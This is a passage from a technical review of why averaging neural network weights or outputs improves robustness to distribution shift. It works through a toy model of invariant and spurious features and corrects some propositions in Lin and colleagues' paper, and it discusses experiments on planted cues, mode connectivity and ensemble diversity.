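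*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a comparison by Zhang and Bottou (2023) between a large network and a group of narrower ones with the same total number of parameters. The two performed similarly on data like the training set, but the group did substantially better when the researchers trained a new linear classifier on each set of features for a related task with shifted data. The 2026 paper also reports that explicitly encouraging diversity improves substantially on groups that differ only by chance.

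These results support the assumption that separately trained networks learn different features, and that one larger network does not learn them all. They are weaker evidence about spurious features, because a new classifier trained on the new task can ignore any feature that is no longer predictive, while an averaged model keeps using its features without that adjustment.

The toy model also assumes that each network has learned some invariant features, and the example of the harmful partner shows how much depends on this assumption. *Towards Understanding Feature Learning in Out-of-Distribution Generalization* gives it some theoretical support. The paper shows that ordinary training learns both invariant and spurious features, but tends to learn the spurious ones faster if they correlate more strongly with the label. It also finds that training methods designed to enforce invariance rarely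 learn new features, so they depend on the features ordinary training has already learned.

Leng, Chen and colleagues build on this idea in *Rich Feature Learning via Diversification*. They call one set of learned features richer than another if it contains all the other's informative features and at least one more. "Informative" means useful on the training data, so spurious features count. Their method, DOREEN, trains several networks at once, with a penalty that pushes their features apart, and joins the features. A second stage trains a classifier with an invariance method, which is supposed to select the invariant features and ignore the rest.

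In one experiment on coloured digits, Leng and colleagues tracked an ordinary network over 1,000 rounds of training. They measured diversity with the Vendi score, which is low when a network's features largely duplicate one another. After the initial randomness wore off, diversity rose briefly and then declined, and accuracy on shifted data followed a similar course. But they measured that accuracy after fitting a new classifier with an invariance method, so the result shows that it is good to have a diverse set of features to select from, not that a model should keep using the spurious ones.

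Leng and colleagues disagree on that point with the stronger reading of Lin and colleagues' conclusion. As a reason for their second stage, they cite earlier work showing that diversity alone is not enough, because it can lead a model to rely on spurious features. The formula supports their view of retraining, since merging two feature sets that share their invariant features lowers t from 1.57 to 1.42 unless something then reduces the spurious weights. An invariance method can reduce those weights deliberately if its training environments reveal which correlations vary, while averaging reduces them less completely but doesn't need such environments.

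Leng and colleagues also prove a limit on an earlier method of finding new features, which retrains a network on the examples it got wrong. If one strong correlation already explains nearly all the training data, the network gets almost no examples wrong, and the method reduces to ordinary training. The toy model is an extreme case because every network in it classifies the training pictures almost perfectly, so the variety of features has to come from differences between networks rather than from correcting their mistakes.

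## Why averaging weights can differ from averaging outputs

WiSE-FT averages weights, but the overlap formula above describes output averaging. In the toy model, the two methods differ once the models being averaged share features. Lin and colleagues use this difference to explain why weight averaging often does better on shifted data.

### How large the difference is

Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Model soups*, fine-tuned a CLIP model on ImageNet 72 times with different training settings and then combined the resulting models. They either used all the models or chose them greedily, starting with the best one and keeping another only if accuracy on held-out images did not fall. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

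| Models combined | What they averaged | ImageNet | Mean of the five shifted sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | weights | 79.97 | 51.45 |
| All | outputs | 81.19 | 50.77 |
| Greedy choice | weights | 81.03 | 50.75 |
| Greedy choice | outputs | 81.90 | 49.44 |

Weight averaging lost about a point on ImageNet and gained 0.7 or 1.3 points on the shifted sets. Random pairs of the models showed the same pattern. Ramé and colleagues also found weight averaging slightly but consistently better on OfficeHome and PACS, two sets of pictures in several visual styles. The difference needs explaining, but it is small next to the 4.9 points that WiSE-FT gained over the better of its two original models.

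Lin and colleagues overstate when they call their account the first explanation of this difference, because *Model soups* had already analyzed when the two methods have similar loss. According to that analysis, this happens when the loss is flat along the line between the models and the predictions are confident. When Wortsman and colleagues tested the analysis's approximation of the difference in loss on some of their models, it correlated strongly with the true difference. The analysis doesn't mention features, though, so it can't show whether spurious ones play any part.

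### Why a shared feature counts four times

Write Φ for a toy model's feature mask and w for its linear classifier, so that its logits for a picture x are wᵀxΦ. With subscripts for the two models, output averaging computes

½(w₁ᵀxΦ₁ + w₂ᵀxΦ₂),

and weight averaging computes

¼(w₁ + w₂)ᵀx(Φ₁ + Φ₂).

Suppose both models use the dog's shape but only one uses the background. Adding the two models' masks counts the shape twice and the background once, and so does adding their classifiers. Weight averaging multiplies these two sums, so the shape counts 2 × 2 = 4 times and the background once. Output averaging multiplies each model's mask by its own classifier before adding, so the shape counts twice and the background once.

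The product of the sums also pairs each model's classifier with the other model's mask. If the models share no features, these extra pairings contribute nothing, because the feature vectors are perpendicular. Every feature then counts once under either method, so both methods make the same predictions.

If we put the factors ½ and ¼ back in, a shared feature keeps its full weight under both methods, while a feature that only one model uses keeps half its weight under output averaging and a quarter under weight averaging. So both methods discount features that the models don't share, but weight averaging discounts them more. This helps if the shared features are mainly invariant and hurts if they are mainly spurious.

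### The same product in a neural network

Real networks don't have masks of zeros and ones. To connect the toy model to them, Lin and colleagues expand a two-layer network around its pre-trained weights. The network computes

f(X) = Bᵀr(AᵀX),

where X is the input, A and B hold the weights of the two layers, and r replaces negative numbers with zero. Fine-tuning changes A₀ to A₀ + a and B₀ to B₀ + b. Assume the changes are so small that the same hidden units stay active, and let D be the matrix that keeps those units and sets the others to zero. Then

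f(X) = B₀ᵀDA₀ᵀX + (bᵀDA₀ᵀX + B₀ᵀDaᵀX) + bᵀDaᵀX.

The first term is the pre-trained network's output, which is the same for every model fine-tuned from it. The terms in brackets are linear in the changes, so it makes no difference whether we average the changes first or the resulting outputs. Only the last term can separate the two methods, because it multiplies a change in one layer by a change in the other. It is called the bilinear term. For two models with changes (a₁, b₁) and (a₂, b₂), subtracting the averaged outputs from the output of the averaged weights leaves

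−¼(b₁ − b₂)ᵀD(a₁ − a₂)ᵀX.

The toy model gives the same expression with w in place of b and Φ in place of a.

If fine-tuning changes only the last layer, a₁ and a₂ are zero and the difference between averaging weights and averaging outputs vanishes, as Wortsman and colleagues noted for WiSE-FT. The difference is also a product of two small quantities, so it shrinks quickly as the models get closer. If each layer changes by about 1%, the linear terms are on the order of 1% of the output and the bilinear term is on the order of 0.01%. Consistent with this, Ramé and colleagues prove that the two methods nearly agree when the weights are close together, and *Model soups* reports similar accuracies for them at small learning rates.

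The analogy fits two fine-tuned models better than it fits WiSE-FT. In WiSE-FT, one of the two models is the pre-trained network, so its changes are zero. Taken literally, the analogy would mean that the zero-shot model has no features. The expansion then implies only that weight averaging keeps a quarter of the fine-tuned model's bilinear term, while output averaging keeps half. We can't tell from the algebra whether the extra quarter that weight averaging discards consists mostly of spurious features. The expansion also covers only two layers, while the CLIP model in these experiments has 12 transformer blocks and a linear layer.

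Both calculations also assume that the models store a feature in the same place. The toy model uses the same vector for "grass" in every network, so it would predict that weight averaging works for any two networks, however they were trained. But *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports that averaging the weights of separately pre-trained language models gave close to random performance on benchmarks. When the models instead continued training from the same pre-trained model, averaging weights did slightly better than averaging outputs.

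Ramé and colleagues found a milder version of this problem when they started fine-tuning from different random last layers. The models became more diverse, which improved output averaging, but their weights were no longer compatible, so weight averaging got worse. Greater diversity therefore helps weight averaging only up to a limit, which the toy model does not include.

### A small example with two shared features

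Lin and colleagues illustrate the difference numerically with two models that again have two invariant and three spurious features each, but now share one of each kind. Together, the models have three distinct invariant features and five distinct spurious ones. We can count cases for a picture of a dog as before.

The invariant features give "dog" a starting count of 4 under output averaging (1 + 1 + 2) and 6 under weight averaging (1 + 1 + 4). The shared spurious feature adds 2 to the class it points to under output averaging and 4 under weight averaging. Each of the other four spurious features adds 1 under either method. The table lists every case in which "cow" beats or ties "dog" under at least one method.

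| Shared spurious feature | Other four spurious features | Weights: dog, cow, camel | Outputs: dog, cow, camel | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cow | 4 cow | 6, 8, 0 | 4, 6, 0 | p⁵/243 |
| cow | 3 cow, 1 camel | 6, 7, 1 | 4, 5, 1 | 4p⁵/243 |
| cow | 3 cow, 1 dog | 7, 7, 0 | 5, 5, 0 | 4(p/3)⁴(1 − 2p/3) |
| cow | 2 cow, 2 camel | 6, 6, 2 | 4, 4, 2 | 6p⁵/243 |
| camel | 4 cow | 6, 4, 4 | 4, 4, 2 | p⁵/243 |

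The methods differ only in the last row, where the shared spurious feature points to "camel" and the other four point to "cow". Output averaging produces a tie between "dog" and "cow", while weight averaging classifies the image correctly because the shared invariant feature has more influence on its prediction.

Counting ties as half an error and doubling for the cases where "camel" takes the place of "cow", we get

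accuracy with averaged weights = 1 − 4p⁴/81 − 8p⁵/243,

accuracy with averaged outputs = 1 − 4p⁴/81 − p⁵/27.

At p = 0.9, these are 0.948 and 0.946, both well above the single model's 0.865 but below the 0.973 that either method achieved without overlap. In this example, the overlap has about ten times the effect of the choice of method.

Proposition 5 in the paper has the labels on the two formulas swapped, which would make output averaging the better method. The labels used above follow the paper's own proof and are consistent with its simulation, where mean accuracy over 1,000 runs was 0.943 for averaged weights and 0.940 for averaged outputs. The swap matters more than an ordinary misprint because Lin and colleagues use this example to show their main intuition about how the methods differ.

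### What the general formula gives

Proposition 3 extends the earlier formula to weight averaging. Let the two models share o_v invariant and o_s spurious features. The accuracy is again F_p(t), now with

t = ((1 − p)(n_s + m_s + 2o_s) + n_v + m_v + 2o_v)/√(n_s + m_s + 14o_s).

The 14 comes from the variance. A spurious feature with weight 4 has 16 times the variance of one with weight 1, and the sum n_s + m_s already counts it twice, which leaves 16 − 2 = 14. Under output averaging the weight is 2, so the corresponding number is 4 − 2 = 2. The formula for weight averaging also has a term for shared invariant features, which the formula for output averaging lacks.

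The table compares the two methods for models with five invariant and 20 spurious features each, at p = 0.9. A single such model has t = 1.57.

| What the two models share | t, averaged outputs | t, averaged weights |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.21 | 2.21 |
| Four invariant features and one spurious | 2.16 | 3.02 |
| All invariant features | 2.21 | 3.79 |
| All spurious features | 1.57 | 1.01 |
| Everything | 1.57 | 1.57 |

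The second row is one of the cases that Lin and colleagues simulated. Accuracy was 0.989 for averaged outputs and 0.999 for averaged weights, so weight averaging removed most of the errors that output averaging left. With favourable overlap, the toy model can produce a difference as large as those measured on CLIP.

Weight averaging can reduce accuracy, as in the fourth row, where the models share all their spurious features and none of their invariant ones. Averaging the weights keeps every spurious feature at full strength but cuts each invariant feature to a quarter, so predicted accuracy drops from 0.948 for a single model to about 0.82. Output averaging would leave accuracy unchanged.

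### How much overlap weight averaging needs

Lin and colleagues turn the comparison into a rule for models with equal numbers of features. Write ρ_v = o_v/n_v for the share of invariant features that the models have in common and ρ_s = o_s/n_s for the share of spurious ones. According to their Proposition 6, weight averaging wins when

ρ_v/ρ_s > 3(1 − p)n_s/n_v.

They present this as a direct consequence of the formulas for the two methods, but those formulas give something else. Going from output to weight averaging multiplies the numerator of t by

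1 + ((1 − p)n_sρ_s + n_vρ_v)/((1 − p)n_s + n_v)

and the denominator by √((1 + 7ρ_s)/(1 + ρ_s)), which is about 1 + 3ρ_s when the overlap is small. Weight averaging has the higher t if the numerator grows by more than the denominator:

(1 − p)n_sρ_s + n_vρ_v > 3ρ_s((1 − p)n_s + n_v).

Collecting the terms in ρ_s and dividing by n_vρ_s gives

ρ_v/ρ_s > 3 + 2(1 − p)n_s/n_v.

The corrected condition is much stricter than the printed one when p is high. At p = 1, the corrected threshold is 3. The printed threshold is zero, so any shared invariant feature would be enough, no matter how many spurious features the models also shared.

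As a check, suppose the models each have 10 invariant and 20 spurious features and share one of each, with p = 0.9. The ratio ρ_v/ρ_s is then 0.1/0.05 = 2. This is above the printed threshold of 0.6, so weight averaging should do better. But the formulas give t = 26.2/√54 = 3.57 for averaged weights and 24/√42 = 3.70 for averaged outputs, so output averaging does better, as the corrected threshold of 3.4 implies.

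The formulas are not reliable for such a close comparison. In the small example from the previous section, they wrongly favour averaging outputs, with t = 1.63 against 1.52 for averaging weights, although the exact count favours averaging weights. A normal approximation works poorly when one feature has four times the weight of the others.

A direct argument avoids the approximation. Compared with output averaging, weight averaging adds 2 to the count for every shared feature (4 instead of 2). Each shared invariant feature adds those 2 to "dog", and each shared spurious feature adds them to whichever class it points to. If the models share at least as many invariant features as spurious ones, no wrong class can gain more than "dog" does. Weight averaging then never turns a correct prediction into a wrong one. This covers the small example and the check above, so weight averaging is in fact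 at least as good in both. (In the check it hardly matters, because both methods are right more than 99.99% of the time.)

The printed condition goes wrong when shared spurious features outnumber shared invariant ones. For example, if each model has five invariant and 20 spurious features, the models share one invariant and three spurious features, and p = 0.9, then the ratio is 0.2/0.15 = 1.33, above the printed threshold of 1.2. But weight averaging makes roughly twice as many errors as output averaging, with t = 1.83 and an accuracy of about 0.975, compared with t = 2.06 and about 0.988.

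So Proposition 6's qualitative claim that weight averaging does better when the models overlap more in their invariant features than in their spurious ones still holds. However, the printed threshold is too lenient, and the threshold that follows from the formulas can be too strict.

### Do real models overlap in the right way?

How weight averaging compares with output averaging in practice depends on how many features real models share. Lin and colleagues expect ρ_v to be high and ρ_s to be low because they think there are few invariant features and many spurious ones, and that each model learns only a limited number. If two models each pick five of six invariant features at random, they will share about four. If each also picks 20 of 400 spurious features, they will share about one. The second row of the table above uses these numbers, and weight averaging does very well there.

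This reasoning could fail for two reasons. First, two models can share a small percentage of their spurious features and still have many in common. Suppose each model has five invariant and 200 spurious features, and they share four invariant features (80%) and 20 spurious ones (10%). At p = 0.9, t is 2.38 for both methods, so weight averaging gains nothing over output averaging. Second, models don't learn features at random. Ordinary training favours whatever correlates strongly with the label, so two models may well learn the same spurious background. A fine-tuned model even starts out with all of the zero-shot model's features, including the spurious ones.

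Lin and colleagues call the claim about overlap a conjecture because they have no rigorous proof of it. It is also hard to test directly. With real photographs, researchers can't easily list which invariant and spurious features a network uses, or which ones two networks share. They can plant known features in artificial pictures, but then they lack a suitable pre-trained model, which weight averaging needs because the averaged models must stay close to it.

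They get around this by comparing tasks on which the overlap should differ. They combine the zero-shot CLIP model with the version fine-tuned on ImageNet, using both methods. Both models should have learned the invariant features relevant to the five shifted versions of ImageNet, because the zero-shot model classifies these pictures well and the fine-tuned model was trained on the same kinds of object. Weight averaging did better than output averaging on these datasets.

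They then test the same pair on four unrelated tasks: classifying 365 types of scene (Places365), 196 models of car (Stanford Cars), 47 kinds of texture (DTD) and 101 dishes (Food101). Fine-tuning on ImageNet should teach a model little about what distinguishes one car or dish from another, so the overlap in invariant features should be close to zero. The theory therefore predicts that weight averaging will do no better than output averaging on these tasks, and the results matched that prediction.

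The result fits the theory, but the evidence is weak. Lin and colleagues infer the overlap from the choice of task and don't measure it. They also compare two groups of datasets that differ in many other ways, and one of those differences could produce the result by itself. ImageNet's classes don't include most of these cars or dishes, so the models need a new last layer for each task. If both models use the same last layer, built from captions as in ordinary zero-shot CLIP, then w₁ equals w₂ and the toy model's difference between the methods is zero, whatever features the two models share.

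## Experiments with spurious cues planted in the data

Lin and colleagues built MultiColorMNIST, a set of coloured digits that closely follows the toy model, to test the theory on data where they knew every cue.

### Thirty-two coloured patches

Each picture in MultiColorMNIST contains a handwritten digit and 32 patches, each in one of ten colours. In training, the digit determines the colour of every patch, using a different colour code for each patch. When the digit is a 5, for example, the first patch is always white and the second is always yellow. In testing, each patch has probability p of taking one of the ten colours at random instead. The digit's shape is the invariant feature, and the patch colours are the 32 spurious features.

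Lin and colleagues trained two small networks on these pictures. Each network had two layers and 64 hidden units, and they differed only in their random starting weights. After 5,000 training steps, the researchers averaged the networks' outputs. They repeated the experiment with 20 random seeds. For comparison, they built SingleColorMNIST, in which all 32 patches have the same colour, so the patches always stop matching the digit at the same time. The table gives mean accuracy in per cent.

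| p | MultiColor: model 1 | MultiColor: model 2 | MultiColor: average | SingleColor: model 1 | SingleColor: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 91.0 | 91.0 |
| 0.5 | 95.8 | 96.1 | 98.1 | 54.9 | 54.9 |
| 0.7 | 71.1 | 71.8 | 78.6 | 37.4 | 37.4 |
| 0.8 | 48.6 | 49.3 | 55.3 | 27.9 | 27.9 |
| 0.9 | 26.0 | 26.6 | 29.3 | 19.3 | 19.3 |

Averaging helps when there are many separate cues, but not when there is only one. In a separate run at p = 0.8, accuracy on MultiColorMNIST rose from 49.3% for one network to 56.0% for two, 62.0% for four, 63.5% for eight and 64.9% for sixteen. On SingleColorMNIST, sixteen networks did no better than one.

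Lin and colleagues do not mention that the SingleColorMNIST results are close to what a classifier using only colour would get. Such a classifier would be right with probability 1 − 0.9p, because a broken colour still matches the digit a tenth of the time. That gives 91, 55, 37, 28 and 19% for the five rows of the table, and the measured values are all within half a point. So these networks seem to have learned nothing useful about the digit's shape. If the same is true on MultiColorMNIST, where the patches are just as reliable in training, the experiment tests only the case with no invariant features. In the toy model, an extra spurious feature always helps in that case, for any p below 1. The experiment can't show how averaging treats invariant features, because training did little to make the networks learn any.

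### Which patches each network uses

To find out which cues a network relied on, Lin and colleagues turned one patch black at a time and recorded how much the prediction changed. A large change meant the network was using that patch. The two networks depended on different subsets of patches, and their average depended on more patches than either.

This check supports the assumption that separately trained networks pick up different cues. The finding about the average is less informative, since an averaged output usually changes when either network's output does. Lin and colleagues present the result as a picture and do not count how many patches the networks share.

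We can get a rough idea of the overlap from the accuracies. Suppose a classifier ignores the digit, counts how many of n patches point to each class, and breaks ties at random. At p = 0.8 it would be right 48% of the time with seven patches, 54% with nine, 66% with 14 and almost 90% with all 32. One trained network therefore does about as well as seven equally weighted patches, and the average of two networks does about as well as nine or ten. If the networks had used separate sets of seven, their average should have reached 66%. Either they share many of their patches or a few patches dominate each network. The levelling off at 65% with sixteen networks also suggests that separate training runs tend to favour the same cues. (This comparison is only approximate. At p = 0.5, one network does about as well as ten equally weighted patches, not seven.)

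### Barriers between models

All of these results are for output averaging. Lin and colleagues left weight averaging on this data to future work because they had no suitable pre-trained model to start from. Other researchers have planted cues to study weights, and some of their results fit poorly with the theory.

Two models are linearly connected if the loss along the straight line between them in parameter space never exceeds the corresponding weighted average of their losses. If it does, there is a barrier between them, and the averaged model may be worse than both. The toy model has no barriers, no matter how different the cues are.

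Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, looked for barriers between image classifiers that used different cues. In one experiment they added a small box to each photograph in the CIFAR-10 dataset, and the box's position indicated which of the ten classes the photograph belonged to. They trained one network on pictures with boxes and another on pictures without. The first network relied on the box, while the second ignored it. They found curved paths of low loss between the two networks but no straight one, even after reordering the neurons of one network to match the other's.

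Taken at face value, this is a serious problem for Lin and colleagues' explanation, which requires the averaged models to use different cues. Averaging weights works only if the loss stays low along the straight line between the models. If models that use different cues were generally separated by loss barriers, the success of WiSE-FT would be evidence that the zero-shot and fine-tuned models use much the same cues.

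Lubana and colleagues' main conjecture is that if there is a barrier between two models, the models use different cues. They do not claim the converse, that different cues always produce a barrier. They do prove, for a simplified network with one hidden layer, that no straight low-loss path connects two models whose cues differ in complexity, meaning roughly how many bends a decision boundary needs to separate the classes. They add that models with different cues of similar complexity, as grass and brown fur might be, may well be connected. Lubana and colleagues' two networks also had less in common than the models in the dog example, which both use the animal's shape, because a network trained with a perfectly reliable box did not use the rest of the picture.

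### Does fine-tuning keep models close enough?

A defender of the theory could reply that fine-tuning usually moves the weights only a little, so the zero-shot and fine-tuned models should remain connected.

Lubana and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments support this reply but also show its drawback. They trained networks on pictures with boxes and then fine-tuned them on pictures without. With a small or medium learning rate, the fine-tuned network generally stayed linearly connected to the original, but it kept using the box. With a large learning rate, it learned to ignore the box, but a loss barrier appeared between it and the original.

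The table shows how strongly a network can still rely on the box after further training. The network first trained on data in which 60% of the pictures had a box, and then on 2,500 pictures without any. The last row is for connectivity-based fine-tuning, which Lubana and colleagues designed to remove a cue. This method deliberately creates a barrier between the new network and the old one, and pulls together the network's internal representations of pictures with and without the box. The figures are accuracy in per cent.

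| Fine-tuning method | No box | Correct box | Box in a random place | Correct box on an unrelated picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium learning rate | 75.7 | 98.4 | 23.6 | 83.4 |
| Small learning rate | 75.8 | 98.7 | 17.5 | 90.1 |
| Connectivity-based | 74.1 | 71.5 | 73.4 | 8.8 |

After ordinary fine-tuning, the networks do well on pictures without a box, but a misplaced box still causes errors most of the time. Averaging such a network with the original network would not correct these errors, because both would make them. Connectivity-based fine-tuning does correct them, but the barrier it creates would probably rule out averaging with the original network.

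Closeness between the two models makes averaging possible, but it also limits how different their cues can be. The models are therefore unlikely to have the independent sets of spurious features that the toy model's most favourable examples assume. Diversification is still possible in WiSE-FT, since fine-tuning can add new cues and keep the old ones.

A shared starting point doesn't guarantee closeness either. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) studied copies of BERT, a pre-trained language model, fine-tuned from the same weights. The copies differed only in the order of the training examples and the random starting weights of the last layer. One task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies did about equally well on ordinary test data, but their performance differed on sentence pairs chosen to expose a shortcut,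 which is to assume that a sentence follows whenever it reuses the other sentence's words. For example, "The dog scared the cat" does not imply "The dog was scared by the cat".

Juneja and colleagues compared the five copies that did best on these pairs with the five that did worst. The best copies were linearly connected to one another, as were the worst, but barriers separated the two groups. Longer training usually did not bring the groups together. On a second task, detecting paraphrases, copies near the edge of the shortcut group sometimes drifted towards the other group, while those near the centre became more settled in place.

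This is a counterexample to the claim that fine-tuning keeps models close, and it involves a shortcut that no one planted. Juneja and colleagues suggest that such barriers could explain why weight averaging has worked less well on text classifiers than on images. They are evidently not a problem for CLIP, since WiSE-FT works well on it.

### What happens to a planted cue when weights are averaged

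Two other studies average the weights of models that started from the same pre-trained model but learned different planted cues. This comes closer to the experiment that Lin and colleagues did not run.

Hess, van de Ven and Tuytelaars (2025), in *Forgetting of task-specific knowledge in model merging-based continual learning*, first trained a network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, with no cues added. Its accuracy was 61.3%. They then trained one copy of this network on pictures with a coloured patch in the top left corner and another on pictures with a patch of black and white noise in the bottom right. Each patch indicated the class but was present only half the time, so training still rewarded using the rest of the picture. Each copy scored above 98.5% on pictures with its own cue and stayed near 61.3% on pictures without one.

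When Hess and colleagues mixed the two copies' weights, the benefit of each cue disappeared quickly as the mix moved away from the copy that had learned it. Accuracy on pictures without cues hardly changed, so learning different cues had not created a barrier there. When both copies had learned the same coloured patch, the mix kept most of the benefit, with a slight dip near the middle. In a variant where the second copy continued training from the first instead of from the original network, accuracy without cues rose to 62.7% between the two copies, higher than either copy alone.

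Zaman, Choshen and Srivastava (2023), in *Fuse to Forget*, found much the same in language models. They fine-tuned copies of BERT to classify film reviews as positive or negative, and planted a different shortcut in each copy's training data. The shortcuts were rules about made-up words inserted into the reviews. For example, one rule set the label by which of two words was present, and another by their order. They trained each copy until it followed its rule more than 95% of the time.

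The average of six such copies followed none of the six rules much better than chance. On the original task, the average was slightly but significantly better than the individual copies. A single model trained on all the data lost only a few of the rules. In another test, two copies shared one rule and each had one rule of its own. Their average kept the shared rule with a small drop in accuracy and mostly lost the other two.

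These results fit the toy model's account of weight averaging, in which a shared feature keeps its full weight and an unshared one loses most of it. If only one of six models uses a feature, averaging the masks divides its weight by six and averaging the classifiers divides it by six again, leaving 1/36 of the original weight, compared with 1/6 under output averaging. It also makes sense that training on the combined data did worse, because nothing in such training discounts a cue that predicts the labels.

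These results fit the phrase "spurious feature diversification" less well. Six unshared cues at 1/36 each add up to only 1/6 of the weight of one cue at full strength, so most of the protection here comes from reducing the total weight on spurious cues, not from spreading it among more of them. Zaman and colleagues call this forgetting, which seems a better description.

The models in the two studies avoid the barriers that Lubana and colleagues found, perhaps because they kept a shared ability to do the task without the planted cue. Neither study fully tests the theory. Hess and colleagues always showed the correct cue or none, so they did not measure how a misleading cue affects the averaged model. Zaman and colleagues used reviews whose planted words disagreed with their content, but each of their model copies had only one or two planted rules. An equivalent of MultiColorMNIST for weight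 averaging would need a pre-trained model and dozens of cues that fail independently.

### The dispute over diversity

Some researchers doubt that diversity explains much of the robustness of averaged models. In *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) averaged the outputs of networks trained separately on the same photographs. For single networks, accuracy on ordinary test images predicts accuracy on many shifted sets quite closely. They asked whether averages do better on shifted data than this relationship predicts.

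Abe and colleagues found that averages of four networks fell on the same line as single networks, for both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Mixing different architectures made no difference. They then compared four averaged networks with one larger network of about the same overall quality. The two improved on a small single network for largely the same pictures, with a correlation of 0.81 on ordinary data and 0.76 on shifted data. Abe and colleagues accept that an average beats its members because the members disagree, but they argue that a better single network would gain just as much under shift.

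MultiColorMNIST is different because every network is practically perfect on the training distribution, so ordinary accuracy predicts none of the gain under shift. WiSE-FT is also an exception, since its lead over the fine-tuned model was far larger on the shifted sets than on ImageNet. Abe and colleagues' averages did not combine a zero-shot model with its fine-tuned version, so their result doesn't contradict the one for WiSE-FT. But if separately trained networks generally relied on different spurious features that failed independently, their averages should show some extra robustness on natural photographs too. They showed none, which suggests that such networks mostly learn the same spurious features, or that few of those features fail on these test sets.

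In a second study, *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023) trained 574 groups of networks and rewarded or penalised disagreement between members. Rewarding disagreement improved 73% of the groups of small networks. It made 61% of the groups of large networks worse, and most of the rest showed no significant change. On ImageNet, the strongest reward they report lowered accuracy from 71.5% to 70.2%. The pattern was the same on a shifted version of CIFAR-10. Abe and colleagues' explanation is that large networks are already right and confident about most pictures, and a reward for disagreement can't be restricted to the pictures they get wrong.

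Abe and colleagues' explanation depends on how often the members are confidently right. The tiny networks in MultiColorMNIST were right about nearly everything in training, so by this explanation their size alone does not account for why the experiment worked.

A better reply is that disagreement in predictions differs from diversity of features. In the toy model, two networks with entirely separate cues agree on every training picture and disagree only when the cues stop matching the labels. Rewarding disagreement during training would push such networks towards errors without giving them any new features. Abe and colleagues limit their claims to diversity in predictions, not in features or weights.

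Their advice for choosing models to average is harder to dismiss. Among more than 1,000 groups drawn from existing networks, the best groups consisted of the most accurate networks, even though their predictions were very similar. More varied groups had a small advantage when the members were equally accurate. The toy model leads to similar advice, because adding a network with many new spurious features and no invariant ones makes the average worse.

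## What the theory predicts for real image models, and what was measured

Lin and colleagues tested their theory on real photographs by checking which pictures each model gets right. If averaging works as it does for the brown dog on the grass, the averaged CLIP should correctly classify some pictures that the zero-shot and fine-tuned models both get wrong. They found many such pictures, especially in the five shifted versions of ImageNet.

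### Eight groups of pictures

The zero-shot, fine-tuned and averaged models can each be right or wrong about a picture, which gives eight groups. Each group's name lists the three results in that order, so FalseFalseTrue means that only the averaged model is right, and TrueTrueFalse means that only the averaged model is wrong.

Lin and colleagues measure how much a group of pictures G adds to the overall gain by

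contribution of G = (C_average − max(C_zero-shot, C_fine-tuned))/N,

where each C is the number of pictures in G that a model gets right and N is the size of the whole test set. Suppose a test set has 1,000 pictures, 200 of them in G, and the zero-shot, fine-tuned and averaged models get 120, 118 and 130 of those right. G then contributes 10/1,000, or one percentage point.

They compute this separately for split pictures, which only one of the two original models gets right, and for all the others. On the others, the original models are both right or both wrong, so their scores are equal, and the contribution is the share of FalseFalseTrue cases minus the share of TrueTrueFalse cases. The two contributions add up exactly to the averaged model's lead over the better original model.

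TrueTrueFalse cases made up about 0.5% of every test set. FalseFalseTrue cases were more common, most of all on shifted data. On ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A, the averaged model did worse on the split pictures than the better original model, so its whole lead came from pictures that both had got wrong. (One passage in the appendix names ImageNet Sketch instead of ImageNet-A, but the main text and a later passage both point to ImageNet-A.)

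This puts a lower limit on the share of FalseFalseTrue cases. WiSE-FT beat the better model by 1.1 points on ImageNet-R and 2.4 points on ImageNet-A. FalseFalseTrue cases must exceed TrueTrueFalse cases by more than these margins, so they make up at least 1.6% of ImageNet-R and 2.9% of ImageNet-A.

### What counts as a gain

The contribution from split pictures is measured against the more accurate of the two original models, so a negative value is not as bad as it sounds. On ImageNet-R, the more accurate model is the zero-shot one, by 12 points. The averaged model would have to get at least as many split pictures right as the zero-shot model to avoid a negative contribution there.

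The table compares two ways of measuring the gain, using the accuracies from Wortsman and colleagues given earlier. All figures are in percentage points.

| Test set | Gap between the two original models | Gain over the better one | Gain over their mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 13.0 | 0.4 | 6.9 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 9.0 | 1.9 | 6.4 |
| ImageNet-R | 12.0 | 1.1 | 7.1 |
| ImageNet Sketch | 1.9 | 5.7 | 6.7 |
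| ObjectNet | 3.4 | 4.3 | 6.0 |
| ImageNet-A | 13.1 | 2.4 | 9.0 |

The gain over the better model varies a lot and tends to be small where the gap is large. The gain over the mean hardly varies, and it is about as large on ImageNet as on the shifted sets. This fits poorly with the toy model, in which every classifier is almost perfect on the training distribution and averaging helps only under shift. Even if ImageNet counts as a shift for the zero-shot model, which never trained on it, the toy model doesn't describe this case, because it assumes that both classifiers learned from the same distribution.

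On average across the shifted sets, the zero-shot and averaged models were right and the fine-tuned model was wrong on 10.6% of pictures. That is more than the averaged model's 9.2-point lead over the fine-tuned model. Averaging therefore improves on a fine-tuned CLIP model mainly by recovering answers that the zero-shot model already had. FalseFalseTrue cases, in which only the averaged model is right, matter more for explaining how the average can beat both models.

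### How two wrong answers can make a right one

Output averaging can give FalseFalseTrue cases only if there are three or more classes and the two models give different wrong answers. Each model must also score the true class above the other model's wrong answer, by a larger margin than the other model scores it below. In the earlier dog example, the model that uses backgrounds scores "cow" 0.2 above "dog", but the model that uses fur scores "dog" 0.4 above "cow".

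TrueTrueFalse cases can't occur under output averaging, however many classes there are, because if both models give the true class the highest logit, so does their average. Lin and colleagues therefore treat these cases as random errors that arise because a network's output isn't linear in its weights. They assume that similar randomness produces some of the FalseFalseTrue cases. To correct for this, the "FalseFalseTrue ratio" plotted in their main text is the FalseFalseTrue share minus the TrueTrueFalse share.

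The correction is sensible but rough. In the paper's toy model, both kinds of case have a systematic cause, because weight averaging counts a shared feature four times and an unshared one once. The table shows two examples where the only possible answers are "dog" and "cow", and the right one is "dog".

| Features of the two models | Each model: dog, cow | Averaged outputs | Averaged weights |
|---|---|---|---|
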